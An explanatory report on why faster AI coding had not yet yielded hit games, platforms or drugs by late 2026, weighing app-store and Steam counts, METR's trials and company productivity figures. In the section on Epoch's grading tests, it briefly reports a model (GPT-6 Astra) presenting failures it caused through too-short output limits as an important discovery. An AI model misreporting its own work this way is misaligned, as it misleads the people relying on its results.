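# Why AI coding gains have not yet produced headline outputs such as new drugs or games

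## The question and the steps between code and a finished product

Coding agents are AI systems that write, edit and test computer code over many steps, with or without supervision. They spread through the software industry in little more than a year. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a survey of more than 300 developers, most of whom had moved from writing code themselves to instructing agents by the winter of 2025–26. Yet people credit these tools with few famous games, mass consumer platforms or approved medicines. Programmers, economists and journalists have debated the reason since 2025. The answer bears on how soon faster coding will change the products that people outside the software industry use.

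### Judge's question and Piper's

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. A month later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted that AI would do perhaps half the development on one project within a year. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) includes both predictions and the doubts of some working engineers.

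One of the doubters was Mike Judge, a developer who had adopted the tools early and liked them. He changed his mind after reading a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Developers in that trial believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Judge then tested himself for six weeks. For each task, he estimated how long it would take by hand, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and timed the result. AI appeared to slow him down by a median of 21%, but he had too few tasks to be sure the result wasn't chance, and he thought he would need another four months of data. He did feel able to rule out that AI had doubled his speed.

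Judge (2025) then turned from his own work to the market. In *Where's the Shovelware?*, he asked "where is the flood of shovelware?" if so many developers had become so productive. Shovelware is cheap, hastily made software released in bulk. He expected a rush of small apps and websites, and "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the main online store for PC games. According to OSnews' *Vibecoding*, a sympathetic summary of the post, he gathered figures on new software from Apple's and Google's app stores, Steam and GitHub (a site where developers store and share code), as well as on new web domains, and found no increase in any of them. He concluded that nobody was releasing more software than before, and told developers who found the tools clunky to trust that impression.

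Shovelware is a good test of whether AI has made coding faster, because it takes little work beyond the code. A bad Tetris clone needs no original design, hardly any art and no marketing budget before it goes on sale. If coding had become several times faster, the effect should have shown up first in software like this. The fact that good products take years does not answer this argument.

Five days later, Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools were becoming useful. He added that only early adopters were using them even then. One manager had told him that the team had an unlimited budget for Anthropic's models, yet none of its developers had used the account in August. He also argued that the lack of a surge in new software doesn't matter, because a single project finished faster than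 a person could have managed alone is enough to show that the tools work. His example was a project of his own that took about three hours of his attention over two days, instead of the weeks he thought it would have taken by hand.

The objection about dates is stronger than the one based on a single quick project, because counts of new apps and games climbed steeply after Judge wrote. The quick project shows that a large gain is possible for somebody, but not how much faster the typical developer has become. Its "weeks by hand" figure is also a self-estimate of the kind that METR's trial had just shown to be unreliable.

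Six months later, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the magazine *The Argument*, applied a much higher standard. AI executives warn of lost jobs and concentrated wealth, and justify the risk by promising scientific and medical advances. In *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, Piper (2026) accepted that AI makes coding and data analysis vastly easier, but asked of the promised science, "where are all the receipts?" The early evidence was thin, and it included a fraudulent paper by a doctoral student at MIT, which claimed that scientists at a large American firm discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool.

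The magazine returned to the subject in June with a debate. Demsas (2026) noted in the introduction that nobody normally requires a business to deliver a major medical breakthrough before counting it as a net good. That is a fair defence of AI companies in general, but a weaker one for companies that have themselves presented a cure for cancer as the reason to put up with AI's downsides.

### Coding tools from 2022 to late 2026

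The phrase "AI coding tools" covers three kinds of tool, and much of the disagreement comes from people arguing about different ones. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, date the first kind, autocomplete, to June 2022, when GitHub launched Copilot. It proposed the next few lines as the developer typed. From early 2025, developers could describe a task in words and have a supervised agent edit several files, run the program and fix what failed, with the developer approving the changes. In May 2025, GitHub added an unattended agent that takes an assigned task, works on a remote machine and returns a finished proposal. The boundary between supervised and unattended agents has since blurred, because products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do both.

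By late 2026, an AI agent can finish a clearly described job in a large program, sometimes replacing days of skilled work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Success varies greatly by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model for its users. METR's latest tests were also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still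 improving quickly at work a computer can check, but do worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful. Building any product involves both kinds of work, since an automatic test can show that a button works but not that anyone wants it.

### From an idea to a user

Suppose two developers run a small app that reminds people to water their houseplants. A customer asks for reminders that pause while she is on holiday. One developer likes the idea and posts it on the app's GitHub page as an issue, which is a short description of a job to be done.

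The developer then writes the code for a switch on the settings screen, two date fields, and a change to the routine that sends the reminders. They record the work as a *commit*, a bundle of changes with a brief description, which the team can undo later. A feature of this size might take one commit or six, depending partly on the developer's habits, which is a reason to be careful with statistics that count commits.

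When the feature seems finished, she opens a *pull request*, a set of proposed code changes that someone else reviews before merging into the main version of the program. Her colleague tries it out and finds that a customer who flies from London to Tokyo gets her reminders back a day early. He asks for a fix, she makes it, and he merges the change.

Customers get the feature only with the next *release*, a version of the program that the team packages, numbers and makes available, in this case through the app stores. The last step is *use*, which depends on the customers. The one who asked for the pause has to install the update, find the switch and turn it on, and most of the others never will. Outsiders can measure use only roughly; Demirer and colleagues had to infer it from the number of ratings or downloads an app collects.

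Demirer and colleagues place the tools at different steps in this chain. Autocomplete only speeds up typing. A supervised agent writes and edits the files, and can also help with review by summarising the changes. An unattended agent can take the holiday request itself and return a complete pull request. In this scheme, none of the three assembles whole projects or puts out releases. So an agent might have the holiday pause ready for review ten minutes after somebody posts the request, but customers might still wait a fortnight because the colleague reviewing it is busy and the next release is not due.

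An agent that speeds up a late step does more for the finished product than one that speeds up an early step by the same factor, because fewer slow steps remain after it. Agents have also been moving beyond writing code. Communications of the ACM describes agents that review code themselves, or move whole systems to newer technology, at a scale where no team could practically read every line.

### What a game and a drug need besides code

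A hit game passes through all of those steps and several others. Designers have to find rules that are fun, usually by building rough versions, watching people play them, and starting again when players get bored. Artists, animators, writers and composers supply most of what the player sees and hears. Testers look for coding problems, such as crashes on different machines, and design problems, such as levels that are too hard or too dull. Marketing starts long before launch, with trailers, demos, festivals and outreach to streamers.

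AI has made the coding step easier, as a case reported by 404 Media shows. The developer Holmér posted about a new puzzle game, and AI-made copies appeared within days. The copiers needed working code and very little else, since Holmér had already done the design. These copies are more or less the clones that Judge could not find in 2025. Being able to make one in a weekend is little evidence of how long it takes to think of a game worth copying.

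Consumer platforms need users as well as working code. A messaging service or video site is worth joining mainly because other people are already on it. A small team with good agents could probably now build a passable copy of a famous platform, but it would have no users at launch.

Writing code is a small part of developing a drug. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein whose activity drives the disease. They look for a molecule that acts on the target, then alter it, often hundreds of times, until it is potent enough, lasts long enough in the body and has no obvious toxic effects. They then study the compound in animals to find out whether it is safe enough to give to people. Human trials follow in three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose people tolerate. Phase 2 gives it to patients, to see whether it seems to work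 and at what dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the existing treatment in a much larger group, often thousands of people. A regulator then reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug. Software helps researchers choose targets, design molecules and analyse data, but the trials take years, and most of that time is spent finding patients, treating them and waiting for the outcomes.

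### Number, use and success

In this report, a *headline output* is a product or result that people outside the field notice and use, such as an approved drug, a hit game, a mass consumer platform or a major scientific result. This definition leaves out much that is valuable. For example, AI that makes mammograms more accurate would find cancers earlier, but, as Demsas' article points out, that is not what everyone means by "curing cancer".

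The complaint that AI coding has produced nothing combines three questions that can have different answers. They are whether people are making more software, whether people are using more of it, and whether anything outstanding has appeared. Judge asked the first, and chose shovelware so that quality would not matter. Piper asked the third, which a count of new apps could not answer. Neither asked about use, where the gap is easiest to see. New releases on Apple's App Store grew by 30% in 2025 while downloads grew by 3%, according to figures Stannard quotes in *Escaping the LLM Coding Rat Race*.

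The three can also diverge in other ways. A game can become a huge hit while total playing time stays flat, because its players spend less time on other games. A company can double the rate at which it improves an existing product without releasing a new one, and that gain would not appear in Judge's charts. GitHub releases are new versions of programs, whereas app-store counts are of new programs, but people often quote the two side by side as if they measured the same thing. Software that firms write for their own use is even harder to count, and Demirer and colleagues list it among the important parts of the market that their data do not cover.

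It is also hard to tell which products exist because of AI agents. If most developers now work through agents, most successful games and apps from here on will contain agent-written code, whether or not they would have existed without it. Searls said his small project would not have, because he would never have bothered to build it. A large studio with a game already half built when the agents arrived may only have released it a little sooner, or with more in it. AI's contribution is clearer in some scientific work, especially in mathematics. Newport, who is not an AI enthusiast, grants that there have been breakthroughs since the summer of 2025, but complains that almost all of them concern code and mathematics.

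There are four main explanations for why faster coding has not yet led to many headline outputs. The coding gains may be smaller than developers and vendors believe. The human work that follows coding, such as review, design and clinical trials, may limit how quickly products are finished, however fast the code is written. Large results may need more time, because big projects take years and organisations are slow to change how they work. Finally, new products may struggle to find an audience, because they compete for time and money that people already spend elsewhere.

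All four explanations can be partly true, even of one product. A studio might code twice as fast while believing it codes five times as fast, lose much of that gain waiting for art and testing, need two more years to finish, and then launch into a store where hardly anyone sees the game. The importance of each explanation also varies by product. Scarce audiences do little to explain the lack of a new cancer drug, since patients would be waiting for it, and a missing Tetris clone can't be explained much by slow human work.

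## What had appeared by December 2026: apps, games and consumer platforms

By the end of 2026, developers were releasing far more software than in 2025, when Judge looked for shovelware. The rise began on Apple's App Store in 2025, reached Python packages by March 2026, and was steepest on Steam that autumn. Hits are harder to attribute to coding agents, partly because game developers rarely have to disclose how they wrote their code.

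### Python packages

Early in 2026, some data still supported the sceptics. In March, Gallagher and Dimmendaal counted the packages on PyPI, a public library of ready-made code for the programming language Python, in *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026). They reasoned that if AI had even doubled programmers' output, a library this large should show some increase. They found no lasting rise in new packages after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, only a few spikes that they attributed to spam and malware.

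Anyone can upload a trivial demonstration as a package, so the researchers also looked at how often programmers updated software people actually used. For each of the 15,000 packages with the most downloads in December 2025, they counted the releases in its first 12 months. The median was 6 for packages that first appeared in 2014, 10 for those from 2019 and 13 for those that first appeared after ChatGPT's release. Much of the increase came before modern coding tools existed, and the researchers thought automated systems for testing and publishing code could explain it just as well.

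The exception was software about AI itself, where popular packages had a median of 21 to 26 releases in their first year, against about 10 for popular packages on other subjects. Less popular AI packages didn't speed up as much, which counts against one explanation Gallagher and Dimmendaal offered, that people who build AI software are the best at using AI. Their other explanation is that more money is going into AI software. Packages on other subjects outnumbered AI packages six to one among those in their sample from 2021, but less than two to one by 2024. If investors are paying more people to work on AI software, the extra releases are poor evidence that each programmer has become faster.

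Then, in an April update, they reported that programmers had created more than 25,000 packages in March 2026, nearly double the figure for March 2025. They did not know whether the increase would last, and one month proves little given the earlier floods of spam. But the number of new apps was also increasing, which makes a real rise in packages more likely.

### Apple's App Store

The longest series of app counts comes from Sensor Tower, a market research firm. According to The Information's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (2026), the number of new apps on the App Store each year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, developers published 235,800 new apps, 84% more than a year earlier.

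Even more new apps appeared in the second quarter. TechSpot (2026) counts almost 560,000 for January to June, which leaves about 324,000 for April to June. The half-year total was double that of the first half of 2025 and nearly equal to the total for all of 2025. At this rate, 2026 would end with more than a million new apps, well above the record of 890,000 set in 2016.

The Information considers AI coding tools the likely cause, and the timing fits. Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited preview in February 2025 and more widely in May. OpenAI released Codex as a preview in May and more widely in October. A small part of the recovery came before these tools. TechSpot puts the lowest year at 2022, with about 420,000 new apps, and Sensor Tower's growth rate implies about 460,000 for 2024. The count therefore grew by roughly a tenth in the two years before the agents arrived and by almost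 a third in 2025, when they did, and then doubled.

TechSpot also reports that most of the new growth comes from people with little or no coding experience. Many use services such as Replit and Bolt.new, which build a whole app from a description in ordinary language. If that is right, the App Store figures mainly show that more people can make software. This counters Judge's complaint that nobody was releasing more of it, but doesn't show how much faster working developers had become, which he also asked. Releases could rise because thousands of beginners published their first app, even if professionals published no more than before. Downloads rose by only 2% in the first half of 2026.

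### Steam

Steam's growth came later and more suddenly. Valve, which runs the store, has required developers since 2024 to disclose certain uses of generative AI on a game's page. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it, but Steam's slop problem is obvious* (2026) gives yearly totals from SteamDB, a site that tracks the store. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

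| Year | Games released | With an AI disclosure | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 (12%) | 16,194 |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 (22%) | 16,493 |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 (42%) | 17,243 |

Games with an AI disclosure account for about nine-tenths of the growth in releases since 2024. Some of them would have come out anyway, and carry a disclosure only because the developer now generates a few images with AI. But the number of games without a disclosure also rose slightly, and it would have fallen if all the games with one would have come out anyway. The simplest explanation is that AI has helped bring several thousand extra games a year to the store.

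Much of the increase came in the autumn. Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026) reports 2,887 releases in September, 3,765 in October and 5,253 in November. The November figure alone was higher than the total for 2016. The first eight months of the year had averaged about 2,200 releases a month, up from about 1,760 in 2025. In November, 53% of new games had an AI disclosure, but the number without one was also unusually high, at nearly 2,500. Some of those developers may have used AI only for code, which Valve doesn't ask about.

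At the end of November, Valve cancelled the February 2027 edition of Next Fest, its regular showcase of free demos, because the number of new games had caused long delays in its reviews. It said new developers were also waiting longer than usual to join the store. Valve did not mention AI, and the monthly totals don't show why the rise became so steep in October. The queue of new developers does resemble TechSpot's account of the App Store, where beginners accounted for most of the growth.

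### What Steam's AI disclosures cover

The 42% in the table does not measure the share of games that AI coded, because Steam's disclosure rules don't cover tools that only make development more efficient. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules* (2026) gives code helpers as an example of such tools. Under the form Valve rewrote in January 2026, developers must disclose generated material if it appears in their marketing, or if it ships with the game and players see, hear or read it, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* (2026). A developer could therefore have an agent write all the code for a game with hand-painted art without disclosing it, but would have to disclose a generated logo in a game coded by hand.

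Valve's form no longer focuses on AI coding tools, but *Content Survey*, the help page for developers filling it in, lists code alongside art and sound among the AI-made content they should describe. Some developers who read the page may therefore disclose their coding tools as well.

For PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* (2026), Shaun Prescott opened the page of every game released on Steam in slightly less than a week in June, and found an AI disclosure on 120 of 338. He had expected mostly translations and store images, and was surprised by how many games used AI for music and artwork. One visual novel had generated art, sound, story and translation, while the developer of *Idlemoor* had generated only the logos on the store page and the makers of *Underwater* had used AI images only as reference for their own art.

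Developers also have reasons to keep quiet about AI when they can. Wen (2026) describes one case in *It might be impossible to develop a game without some amount of AI exposure*. Developers at House House, the studio behind the acclaimed hit *Big Walk*, ran out of ideas for fixing a bug and used some lines of code based on a chatbot's answers. Steam's rule did not cover this, but the studio faced a public row when it confirmed what it had done. Nineteen jurors of the Independent Games Festival have since pledged not to vote for any game that used generative AI, and their pledge expressly covers code.

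Wen also spoke to an independent developer, who asked not to be named, who gets much more out of these tools. This developer used to spend 80% of their time working out how to build each feature, and can now think about whether the game needs it. In a large studio, the same person would write specifications, persuade engineers and producers, and wait weeks for a result that now takes an afternoon. Nobody knows how many developers work this way, because they would not show up in Steam's figures.

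### Hit games

*Slotbound* is the clearest case of a commercial hit that depended on AI coding. A solo developer using the name Optima Arch released it in mid-November 2026 for $9.99. Players spin a slot machine to summon fighters, merge weak ones into stronger ones, and hold off waves of enemies. GamesRadar+'s *A solo developer's first game made $1.3 million on Steam in a week* (2026) reports that the game sold more than 200,000 copies in six days and grossed nearly $1.33 million in its first week.

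Optima Arch was open about using AI long before the release. According to *Stworzył swoją pierwszą grę z pomocą AI i osiągnął ogromny sukces* (Berlik, 2026), AI helped mainly with programming, and also with visuals and promotional material. The developer personally designed the rules, tested the game, fixed bugs, balanced the difficulty, and checked and refined the AI's output. *Slotbound Sold 200,000 Copies on Steam in Its First Week* (Stewart, 2026) reports that Optima Arch had almost no experience of programming or game development, spent about eight months building the game with AI coding tools, and then adjusted the systems, balance and interface by hand. Optima Arch says work began just over a year before the release, so the adjustments may have taken several months.

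This evidence comes from the developer, but game developers in 2026 had little to gain by exaggerating AI's role. It is also fairly strong evidence that the game would not exist without AI, because the developer could barely program and would have had to learn or pay a programmer. AI's part in the game's popularity is less certain, since players seem to enjoy choosing which fighters to keep and merge, and the design was the developer's own work.

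A second beginner's game did far less well. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, profiled a 45-year-old personal trainer in Japan who made *FireField*, a game in the style of *Diablo*, in three months for about $400. AI wrote all 120,000 lines of code, mostly through Claude Code. The trainer described each feature in everyday language, had the AI restate the request to check that it had understood, and judged the result by playing. Every two weeks he had the AI reorganise the code, which otherwise became too tangled for it to work on. The game has random dungeons, 100,000 kinds of equipment and subtitles in 95 languages, but it was rough and full of bugs. By June it had 27 reviews on Steam.

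Both developers used AI to make working games without knowing how to program. *Slotbound* took much longer, and a good part of the extra time seems to have gone into making it fun. Two games are too few to show that this made the difference, and luck is an obvious alternative explanation.

*Meccha Chameleon*, a hide-and-seek game in which players paint their white bodies to blend into the scenery, sold far more copies. It came out on 9 June 2026 at $5.99 and had sold 15 million copies by 5 July, according to *Steam Best-Selling Game of 2026 Passes 15 Million Copies Sold* (Fischer, 2026). *Kein 007 oder Forza* (PC Games, 2026) puts sales of *Forza Horizon 6*, a racing game from a major publisher, at about 8 million copies, and sales of the James Bond game *007 First Light* at about 3 million. *Meccha Chameleon* had sold 20 million copies by September, when the Japanese site Game Spark (2026)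 interviewed its developer.

A tiny team made *Meccha Chameleon*, the year's surprise best-seller, but it is unclear whether AI helped. Fischer credits a solo developer, Lemorion 1224, while Young (2026) reports in *Two indie devs spent 2 months making a $5 game* that two people made it in two months. Neither Fischer nor PC Games mentions AI in the game's development, and Steam's rule would not have required Lemorion to disclose a coding agent. The short schedule is weak evidence of AI use, since the idea is simple and small teams made quick hits long before these tools. Unless the developer says more, the game should not be counted as an AI success or as evidence that people can do without AI.

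Several large games also disclose AI use, including *Crimson Desert*, *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27*, according to GamesRadar+. Where the purpose is known, it is usually to make content. *Arc Raiders*, a very successful shooter, uses text-to-speech software to generate lines and callouts for its characters. The software uses the voices of paid actors, according to PCGamesN's *A viral AI clip is being transformed into a full-on RPG*. The store page of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* mentions AI for some assets without identifying them, according to Gamepressure's *Discussion about AI label on Steam continues*, and players suspect that the posters and calling cards are among them. The disclosure for *Tomb Raider: Legacy of Atlantis*, quoted by Nintendo Wire, states that AI helped with early exploration and temporary content that people later replaced or refined.

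None of these three disclosures is evidence that agents wrote a significant part of the game. The studios may well use agents to write code, as most software companies now do, but they do not have to disclose it.

### Consumer platforms

Even less can be credited to agents among consumer platforms. TechSpot's account of the App Store surge mentions copies of established apps, apps with serious privacy problems and apps that do not work as advertised, but no new social network, messaging service or marketplace with a mass following.

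The weak growth in total downloads does not rule out a large new platform. People downloaded apps other than games about 25.5 billion times in the second quarter of 2026, according to Sensor Tower figures in *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026). A new service that won 100 million users in those three months would have added only 0.4% to the total. But a service that size would be hard to overlook, so the lack of any mention in accounts of the surge is some evidence against one. Smaller platforms, or ones popular in a single country, could more easily have gone unnoticed.

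Some people would reply that the chatbot is already the new platform. Chatbots have more than a billion users, which few consumer products have reached. Schwarzenbach reports that generative AI apps were also the main source of growth in worldwide revenue from apps other than games, which rose by 14.6% in a year to $24.4 billion in the second quarter. Revenue from mobile games fell by 4.5%. Gallagher and Dimmendaal found a similar pattern among Python packages, where the burst of activity was in software about AI.

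Chatbots are a headline output of AI research but a poor example of what faster coding can do, because ChatGPT appeared more than two years before agents that could edit and run whole programs. People also use ChatGPT for its answers, which come from the underlying model, and the app around that model is fairly simple. Coding agents did not create the audience for chatbots, though they have probably helped companies improve the products since their release.

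The reply explains more persuasively why other platforms and apps are missing. Someone who wants to adjust a recipe for six people or plan a month of training for a race can now ask a chatbot instead of looking for an app. The chatbot may even write a small program to do the job, which the user never sees and no app store counts. In that case, people are getting some of the benefit of easier coding without anything that looks like a new product. Sensor Tower's figures are compatible with this, but they would look much the same if people liked chatbots and had no use for most of the new apps.

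## The view that the coding gains are smaller than claimed

The shortage of hits and new platforms is a puzzle only if coding has become much faster. If agents save a typical programmer a few hours a week, there is no reason to expect a wave of famous games. This view has more support than the companies' announcements suggest, because most of their figures do not measure productivity, and experiments that do measure it have found much smaller gains.

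### What the companies' figures count

Anthropic has made the largest claims. In June 2026 it said its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The company also said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out. According to Infobae's report on Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude's share of code contributions was over 90% in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

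The share of code written by Claude could reach 90% without any increase in output. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day, and who now writes 10 while Claude writes 90, produces as much code as before. She may have more free time, or she may spend that time checking Claude's code.

Code per engineer measures how much code is written, but its jump from 8 to 45 is hard to read as a change in productivity. The lower figure covers April to June and the higher one July to September, so if both count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. It seems much more likely that agents began to write code more freely, including tests, experiments and drafts that nobody kept, than that a large company got five times as much done.

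OpenAI's figures mostly show how heavily its staff use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Agent-workdays measure running time, so an agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing usable adds a full workday. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's warning that a switch to more expensive models could account for part of the rise. OpenAI also describes data on how much code its researchers produce as easy to gather but "hard to interpret".

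Success rates are a closer measure of productivity. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and its rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to the agents, so the agents may have improved less than these figures suggest.

For a rough estimate of the time saved at these rates, suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a researcher needs half an hour to brief an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. With a 23% success rate, she spends an average of 2.8 hours per task, a saving of 6%. With a 46% success rate, she spends 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%, which makes her about 1.4 times as fast. She would gain more if she could rescue half-finished attempts or run several agents at once, and less if she missed some of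 their mistakes. But a speedup close to eightfold would require very different assumptions.

OpenAI's researchers seem to estimate a similar gain. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents would have to make the remaining people about 1.7 times as productive to offset the loss. The true figure is probably lower, because each remaining researcher would have more computing power. This is only an opinion, but it comes from people who use agents more than almost anyone else.

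### The first randomised trials

Randomised trials assign AI use at random, by person or by task, so that the keenest or fastest programmers do not all end up in one group. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2024) reports the largest trial, which combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave a random group access to GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool, and developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, counted as pull requests.

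Even with so many people, the estimate was imprecise, and a true gain of anywhere from about 6% to 46% would fit the data. Less experienced developers gained more. Developers can also raise their count of pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller ones, though those in the trial had no obvious reason to do so. A gain of about a quarter from autocomplete alone is a good result, but it is far too small to cause a surge of new apps.

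METR's 2025 trial, the one that changed Judge's mind, tested newer tools on work where AI could help less. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects, and most had contributed to their project for years. According to Fortune, they were experienced and expected AI to speed them up. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running the Claude models of early 2025.

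Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, but METR found that they had taken 19% longer. They thought they had worked about one and a half times as fast as they had.

These developers had little to gain from the tools. They already knew their code well, and their projects had strict standards for tests, documentation and style, many of them unwritten, which the AI often failed to meet. They rejected or rewrote most of what it produced. A beginner starting a new program is in nearly the opposite position, so the trial is poor evidence about the people now publishing so many apps on the App Store, though it is better evidence about engineers who maintain large, mature products.

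### METR's second trial

METR (2026) began a second trial with better tools in August 2025. Its 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, completed more than 800 tasks, but agents had become so popular by then that the method was becoming unreliable. The table compares the results of the two trials.

| Developers | Tools | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
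| 10 of these, in the second trial | Late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taken at face value, these numbers support the sceptics' view. The best estimates are that returning developers were about 1.2 times as fast with AI and that new recruits gained almost no speed. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

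METR does not take the results of its study at face value, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

When developers keep tasks out of a trial because AI would help with them, AI looks less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten four-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. It saves her 25% across all ten, but if she leaves the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial finds no saving. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR forbade AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running,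 and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

The pay had also fallen, from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some developers who would have accepted the rules for more money. Still, the refusals suggest that developers value working with AI. METR was offering to pay them for tasks they chose on their own projects, and they could use AI on half of those tasks. For every two hours of work, a developer who refused gave up $100 to avoid one hour without AI. Some of that reluctance may be about comfort rather than speed. Another participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and people also take an Uber for comfort when walking would be nearly as quick.

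If the missing tasks make up a third of a developer's working hours, and AI saves 90% of the time on them (as in the example of 2 hours instead of 20) and 4% on everything else (as for the new recruits), the developer's total time falls by about a third. The developer then works about 1.5 times as fast, which is far above the trial's estimate but far below the multiples of code that companies report. METR also thinks the bias is limited, because the refusals seem to involve a minority of developers and tasks. It concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

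It is now considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials that give everyone the same tasks, and trials in which each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding back the work that suits AI best, but people who refuse to work without AI could still decline to take part.

### Why people overestimate the gain

Much of the evidence for large gains consists of programmers' own estimates, and developers in METR's first trial overestimated their gains by a factor of about 1.5. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, published by VibecodedThis, reproduces results from a METR survey in early 2026, in which technical workers reported that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. If they overestimated by the same factor, the real gain would be between 1.1 and 1.4. That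 correction is crude, since the survey asked about value and the trial measured time. People may also have become better judges of tools they now use all day, though nobody has shown that they have.

Lines of code are also a misleading measure, because an agent may write far more of them than a task needs. Suppose the developers of the houseplant app need a calendar for choosing holiday dates. Working by hand, one of them would connect a ready-made calendar with 20 lines of code, while an agent might write a new one in 400. The customer would see the same calendar, but the team would have 380 more lines to maintain. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) points out that in the data of Demirer and colleagues, AI raised lines of code more than tenfold but releases by far less. Counts of activity also become unreliable once employees know that managers are tracking them. Amazon shut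 down an internal leaderboard of AI use after staff gamed it, according to VibecodedThis.

Company figures and testimonials overstate the typical gain because they draw heavily on keen adopters, the kind of developers whose refusal to take part skewed METR's second trial the other way. These developers are the most likely to write enthusiastic posts about agents, and AI companies employ many people like them. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI also get the best models early and have budgets that few other firms would approve. Use was much lower elsewhere. In February 2026, when Claude Code was already writing most of Anthropic's own code, METR put its share of commits on GitHub at about 4%. Other agents wrote some of the rest, but the gap is still very wide.

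People also tend to measure the gain on tasks they would not have done without AI. Searls would never have built his three-hour project by hand, so AI did not save him the weeks it would have taken. The program was worth at least three hours of his time to him, but less than those weeks.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, whose code is public. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up each person's estimates by day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of working days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, compared with about 1% in the second half of 2025.

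Nobody can do 24 hours' worth of work in a normal day without help, so AI must have added something if the estimates are roughly right. But on the median pull request, the highest of the models' three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or something simpler. And on three-quarters of working days, these engineers, who build a coding agent, produced work that would have taken less than 12 hours without AI.

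### Grading the finished work

The sceptics can also point to the quality of AI's output. An agent that finishes a task in ten minutes saves little time if somebody then spends the afternoon correcting its work.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. In October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing such short outputs that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

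The test's one clear success was making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped the task, and Epoch now partly automates it. When newer models came out in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to keep their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings.

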